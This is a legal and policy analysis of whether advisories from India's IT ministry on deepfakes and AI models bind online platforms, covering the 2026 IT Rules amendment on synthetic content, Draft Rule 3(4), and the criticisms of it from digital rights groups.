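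The groups asked each company to identify risks to the election, set up an internal task force, and adopt "reasonable, proportionate, and effective" measures against manipulated media. They suggested directing voters to official information, teaching media literacy, adding fact-checking labels, and helping users see where content came from. They also wanted platforms to label AI-generated and manipulated media clearly.

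IFF and MeitY therefore agreed about labels, but IFF did not ask platforms to embed the identity of a video's creator, seek approval for AI models or remove misinformation in general. When IFF discussed removal in its letters to companies, it relied on the existing 24-hour rule for victims' complaints and warned that a platform could lose safe harbour by ignoring that rule. IFF did not object to using safe harbour to enforce a duty that was actually in the Rules.

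The letter to the Election Commission is more awkward for IFF's position, because the groups urged the commission to "direct" platforms to take these steps. A critic could reasonably ask why directions from one public body are acceptable when advisories from another are not. The groups cited Article 324 of the Constitution, which puts the commission in charge of elections and, they argued, gives it plenary powers to deal with new threats to elections. MeitY has no comparable general power and depends on the IT Act. That difference is significant, but it does not settle how far the commission's authority over elections extends to technology companies' internal procedures.

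### More advisories in September

MeitY kept issuing advisories after the election. On 3 September it urged intermediaries to act against prohibited content "proactively and at the earliest possible opportunity", according to Mondaq's *Advisory by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology for intermediaries*. The advisory cited a case in which the Bombay High Court ordered Meta and other defendants to take down content within ten hours of a complaint from the National Stock Exchange. Such an order binds the parties to the case, and the IT Rules still gave other platforms longer. On 13 September MeitY sent another advisory to significant social media intermediaries about their additional duties.

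MeitY changed how it described the legal status of its AI advisories between March and November. Vaishnaw said in March that they were not binding. In its answer of 29 November, MeitY told the Rajya Sabha that it had issued them "under" the IT Rules, but did not name the rule that allowed it to do so.

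## Has the ministry since gained the power to make its advisories binding?

As of early December 2026, MeitY has apparently not gained the power to make its advisories binding. It has, however, made several of its demands about deepfakes binding on platforms by turning them into rules. In March 2026 it proposed Draft Rule 3(4), which would oblige platforms to follow its advisories, but there are no reports that the rule is in force.

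### Deepfakes enter the IT Rules

In October 2025 MeitY published draft amendments on "synthetically generated information", a category that includes deepfakes. According to CADE, IFF accepted that the government had good reason to act against non-consensual intimate images and election manipulation. But it thought the definition too broad, and it warned of intrusive monitoring and of "compelled speech", since the draft made labels compulsory. The objection to compulsory labels is slightly at odds with IFF's 2024 letters, which asked platforms to label AI-made media clearly. IFF could reply that asking companies to label content is different from legally requiring it.

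MeitY notified the final amendment on 10 February 2026, and it took effect on 20 February. Mondaq's *MeitY Notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) notes that the ministry had narrowed the definition to exclude routine and good-faith uses. It now covers audio and visual material that looks real and shows a person or event in a way people would probably take for real. IFF was still unhappy, partly because the final text contained "sweeping new prohibitions" that the consultation draft had lacked, according to NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026).

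Several of the new duties, which the legal publisher SCC Online (2026) sets out one by one, had begun as demands in the advisories:

| Subject | Advisories of 2023 and 2024 | IT Rules since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders to users | At every login | At least once every three months |
| Labels | Label or metadata on possible deepfakes | Clear label on images and video; spoken notice before audio |
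| Metadata | Should identify a user who alters the content | Should include a unique identifier or identify the tool used, where technically feasible |
| Removal after a court order or official notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |

MeitY asked for less in the rule on reminders than in the December 2023 advisory. The metadata rule is also milder, because it concerns the software and not the person who used it. The duties to label and embed metadata fall on companies that offer tools for making synthetic content, which partly meets the objection lawyers raised in 2024 about sites that merely host videos. Significant social media intermediaries have a separate duty to ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer and label the content.

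MeitY went much further on removal than the advisories did. The three-hour takedown limit dates from the February amendment, as Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) confirms, although The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) described it as a proposal in August.

MeitY made these changes under its rule-making powers, according to Bar & Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content* (2026), and published them in the Gazette. It also had to correct its mistakes there, and its *Corrigenda* (2026), dated 26 February, fixed a passage that had cited the code of criminal procedure without the penal code. The error was minor, but anyone could read both it and the correction, whereas in December 2023 reporters could not get the text of the advisory.

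Apar Gupta's objection no longer applies to labels, metadata and quarterly reminders, because MeitY used the procedure he said it needed. In July, the government told Parliament that an intermediary loses its safe harbour if it breaks the new rules, as ANI (2026) reported in *AI Safe Harbour Rules*. The government added that whether an AI chatbot counts as an intermediary depends on the service it provides. This is much more careful than Chandrasekhar's 2024 claim that Gemini had directly violated the intermediary rules.

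### What Draft Rule 3(4) would add

On 30 March 2026, less than seven weeks after the February amendment, MeitY published another draft in *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026). Under clause (a), an intermediary "shall comply with and give effect to" any advisory that the ministry issues by written order. The same applies to codes of practice, guidelines, clarifications and several other kinds of document. All must relate to the "implementation, interpretation or operationalisation" of Part II of the Rules, which contains the due diligence duties.

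Clause (b) sets conditions. Each document must:

- be in writing;
- name the statutory provision or other legal basis for it;
- specify which intermediaries it covers and what they have to do;
- be consistent with the IT Act and the Rules.

Clause (c) makes compliance part of an intermediary's due diligence under section 79. MeitY's warnings in 2023 were partly wrong because Rule 7 removes safe harbour only for breaches of the Rules. With Draft Rule 3(4) in force, ignoring a valid advisory would be such a breach.

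MeitY could reissue its demand for login reminders in writing, citing the existing rule on reminders and addressing the demand to all intermediaries. The demand would arguably be consistent with that rule, because "at least once every three months" allows more frequent reminders. A platform that sent only the four reminders a year that the Rules require could then lose safe harbour.

The demand of 1 March 2024 for government permission to launch AI models would be harder to revive. Part II has no approval scheme for the ministry to implement, interpret or operationalise, so a company could argue that the demand failed the conditions. SFLC.in (2026) warned, however, that an advisory on AI models could become binding if MeitY issued it after the rule took effect. That is clearly right for the labelling parts of such an advisory but more doubtful for a permission requirement. Even so, a company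 that refused to seek permission would risk losing its safe harbour if a court rejected its argument.

The draft doesn't make clear whether it covers advisories MeitY has already sent. SFLC.in assumed it would apply only to later ones. Clause (a) contains no such limit, but an old advisory that named no legal basis would not meet the requirements of clause (b).

### The case for the rule

MeitY described the amendments as "clarificatory and procedural" and argued that they would improve legal certainty and make its directions easier to enforce. The argument about certainty has some merit. In March 2024, companies received a signed letter addressed to every intermediary and platform, but a minister's post on X excused startups. Draft Rule 3(4) would require the ministry to state in the document itself whom it covered, and a post on X would presumably not count as a written order. The ministry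 would also have to state a legal basis, which companies could dispute.

The description "clarificatory" is harder to accept, since under the draft a platform could no longer choose to follow the Rules but ignore an advisory. The digital rights group Access Now (2026) made the same complaint in its submission, under the heading "Turning advisories into law", and argued that such a change belonged in primary legislation.

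### Whether a rule can confer the power

IFF published its first response on the day of the draft, and NewsClick's *MeitY Draft Rules an SOS for Digital Rights* (2026) reprints it in full. IFF called on MeitY to withdraw the amendments. Its central legal argument is that the government may use section 87 only to carry out the provisions of the IT Act. The draft relies on two clauses of that section, one on guidelines for intermediaries and one on procedures for blocking content. IFF pointed out that Justice Chandurkar had found, in the Kunal Kamra case, that the amendment on government fact-checks did not properly fall under either clause. It expected a rule on advisories to fail in the same way.

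Four researchers at National Law University Delhi developed the argument further in *CCG NLUD's Written Submission* (Sarkar, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), distinguishing between what a rule contains and how the government makes it. On content, they accepted that MeitY may make rules listing the steps a careful intermediary has to take. But Draft Rule 3(4) would count whatever the ministry later writes as such a step, without listing any itself. On procedure, section 87(3) requires the government to lay every rule before Parliament, but MeitY would not have to lay the advisories, even though they would have the same effect as rules.

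Parliament would see Draft Rule 3(4) itself and could reject it, but members would be considering a general power without knowing what MeitY would later demand under it. Section 79 lets the government set guidelines only by making rules, so one rule probably can't authorise the ministry to skip that process from then on.

The objection is weaker when an advisory only fills in technical detail. The February amendment requires a clear label on synthetic images, and somebody has to decide what counts as clear. SFLC.in itself asked for specific labelling standards, though it wanted them in the amendments. A court might therefore uphold the rule for details like these but not let MeitY use it to create new duties. The Kamra precedent could also be overturned, since SFLC.in notes that an appeal is pending before the Supreme Court.

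SFLC.in added that the Constitution lets the state restrict speech only by law, and that, on its reading of the Supreme Court's decision in Bijoe Emmanuel v State of Kerala, executive instructions without statutory force are not law. The Global Network Initiative likewise wrote that advisories "carry no independent legal authority". Its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) argued that the draft "collapses the distinction between a lawful order and an administrative preference", and that platforms would respond by removing too much. MeitY's best reply is that the authority would come from the new rule, not the advisory, but this depends on whether section 87 allows such a rule.

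All these critics also relied on Shreya Singhal, the Supreme Court decision under which a platform must remove a post only after a court order or a government notification. This argument seems weaker, because the draft would leave the rule on takedown notices in place and would attach advisories to due diligence, a separate condition of safe harbour. The Global Network Initiative described the draft as covering instructions "to remove or disable access", but the draft does not contain those words. The precedent would matter much more if MeitY used an advisory to demand the removal of particular posts.

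### No duty to publish

None of the conditions in clause (b) requires MeitY to publish an advisory or consult anyone about it. IFF raised this again in comments it sent the ministry on 6 April, which The Wire's *Neither 'Clarificatory' Nor 'Procedural'* (2026) summarises. IFF cited a letter MeitY had sent privately to X on 2 January 2026, accusing the company of failing in its due diligence over the chatbot Grok. IFF had also warned in March that an unpublished advisory could meet the legal-basis requirement circularly, by citing only section 79.

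MeitY could resolve most of this complaint by adding a clause on publication. That would not fix the section 87 problem, but users would at least know which instructions their platforms were following. The ministry was not especially open about the consultation either. It promised never to disclose the submissions, so that people could comment "without any hesitation", and at first allowed only fifteen days for comments. It later moved the deadline from 14 April to 7 May, according to SFLC.in's *The Draft IT Rules Amendment 2026* (2026).

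### Does the proposal concede that earlier advisories were not binding?

MeitY proposed a rule "mandating compliance" with its advisories and gave enforceability as a reason. The proposal suggests that platforms did not already have to obey advisories, which is consistent with Vaishnaw's statement in March 2024 that the AI advisory was not binding.

The draft is not a formal admission, though. Governments do sometimes amend rules to settle doubts about duties they believe already exist, and MeitY can still argue that it was doing so because it called the draft clarificatory. A company accused of ignoring the December 2023 advisory could cite the proposal as evidence of how the ministry understood its own powers, but it would do better to rely on the wording of Rule 7.

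MeitY had already become more careful about its threats. In an advisory on obscene and other unlawful content, apparently from late December 2025, it warned of prosecution for breaches of the IT Act or the IT Rules, according to the passage in NE Herald's *Centre warns social media platforms of legal action over obscene unlawful content*. That passage contains no threat over breaches of the advisory itself. Yet SCC Online's *MeitY Advisory to Social Media Platforms on Unlawful Online Content* introduces a list of penalties with the words "Violations of this advisory are punishable under". A nervous compliance department could also conflate breaches of the advisory with breaches of the law, as this legal publisher did.

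### Still a draft in December 2026

On 22 August an official told the Hindustan Times that MeitY "may" notify the rule on advisories separately from the rest of the package. The newspaper's headline, *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026), was more definite. No later report of a notification has been found.

Meanwhile the ministry kept sending advisories. On 8 October it wrote to large platforms about false and manipulated content connected with protests, and asked them to label synthetic material, especially where it purported to show current events. Business Standard's *Govt asks social media firms to act on unlawful content* (2026) attributed its account to unnamed sources. Nearly three years after the first deepfake advisory, reporters were still learning about these documents second-hand. The ministry specified that platforms must act in line with the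 IT Act and the Rules, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026).

No court appears to have ruled on whether a MeitY advisory binds anyone. The likeliest place was the Delhi High Court, where the lawyer Chaitanya Rohilla and the journalist Rajat Sharma had filed petitions about deepfakes. But they wanted the government to regulate more, and their cases led to a committee on the subject, not to a known decision on advisories. (The same court also has the challenges to the 2021 Rules on digital news, which are separate cases.)

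### The advisory on takedown notices

On 5 October 2026 Justice Tribhuvan Dahiya of the Punjab and Haryana High Court set aside a police order for Facebook to disable a news company's page. He held that authorities must give the user a copy of a takedown notice when they send it to the platform. The IT Rules contain no such requirement, but he read it into them as a matter of natural justice, according to Bar & Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order*.

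MeitY then issued an advisory asking platforms to share government takedown notices with the affected users and to explain the action taken and the alleged violation, as Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported on 2 December. The advisory does not cover blocking orders under section 69A of the IT Act, which follow a separate procedure. It also makes platforms responsible for informing users, whereas the judge had given that responsibility to the authorities.

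Many users could benefit. Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 28,000 in the same period of 2025. They describe Raman Kumar, an Instagram user in Delhi who lost a video on caste and the women's reservation bill without learning who had asked for its removal.

But the advisory has the same legal weakness as those of 2023. If a platform ignores it, Kumar can't enforce it, and without Draft Rule 3(4) the platform doesn't lose safe harbour merely for keeping quiet. IFF's position therefore disadvantages users when the ministry asks for something they would want. MeitY could avoid that by writing the duty into the IT Rules, as it did with labels in February.
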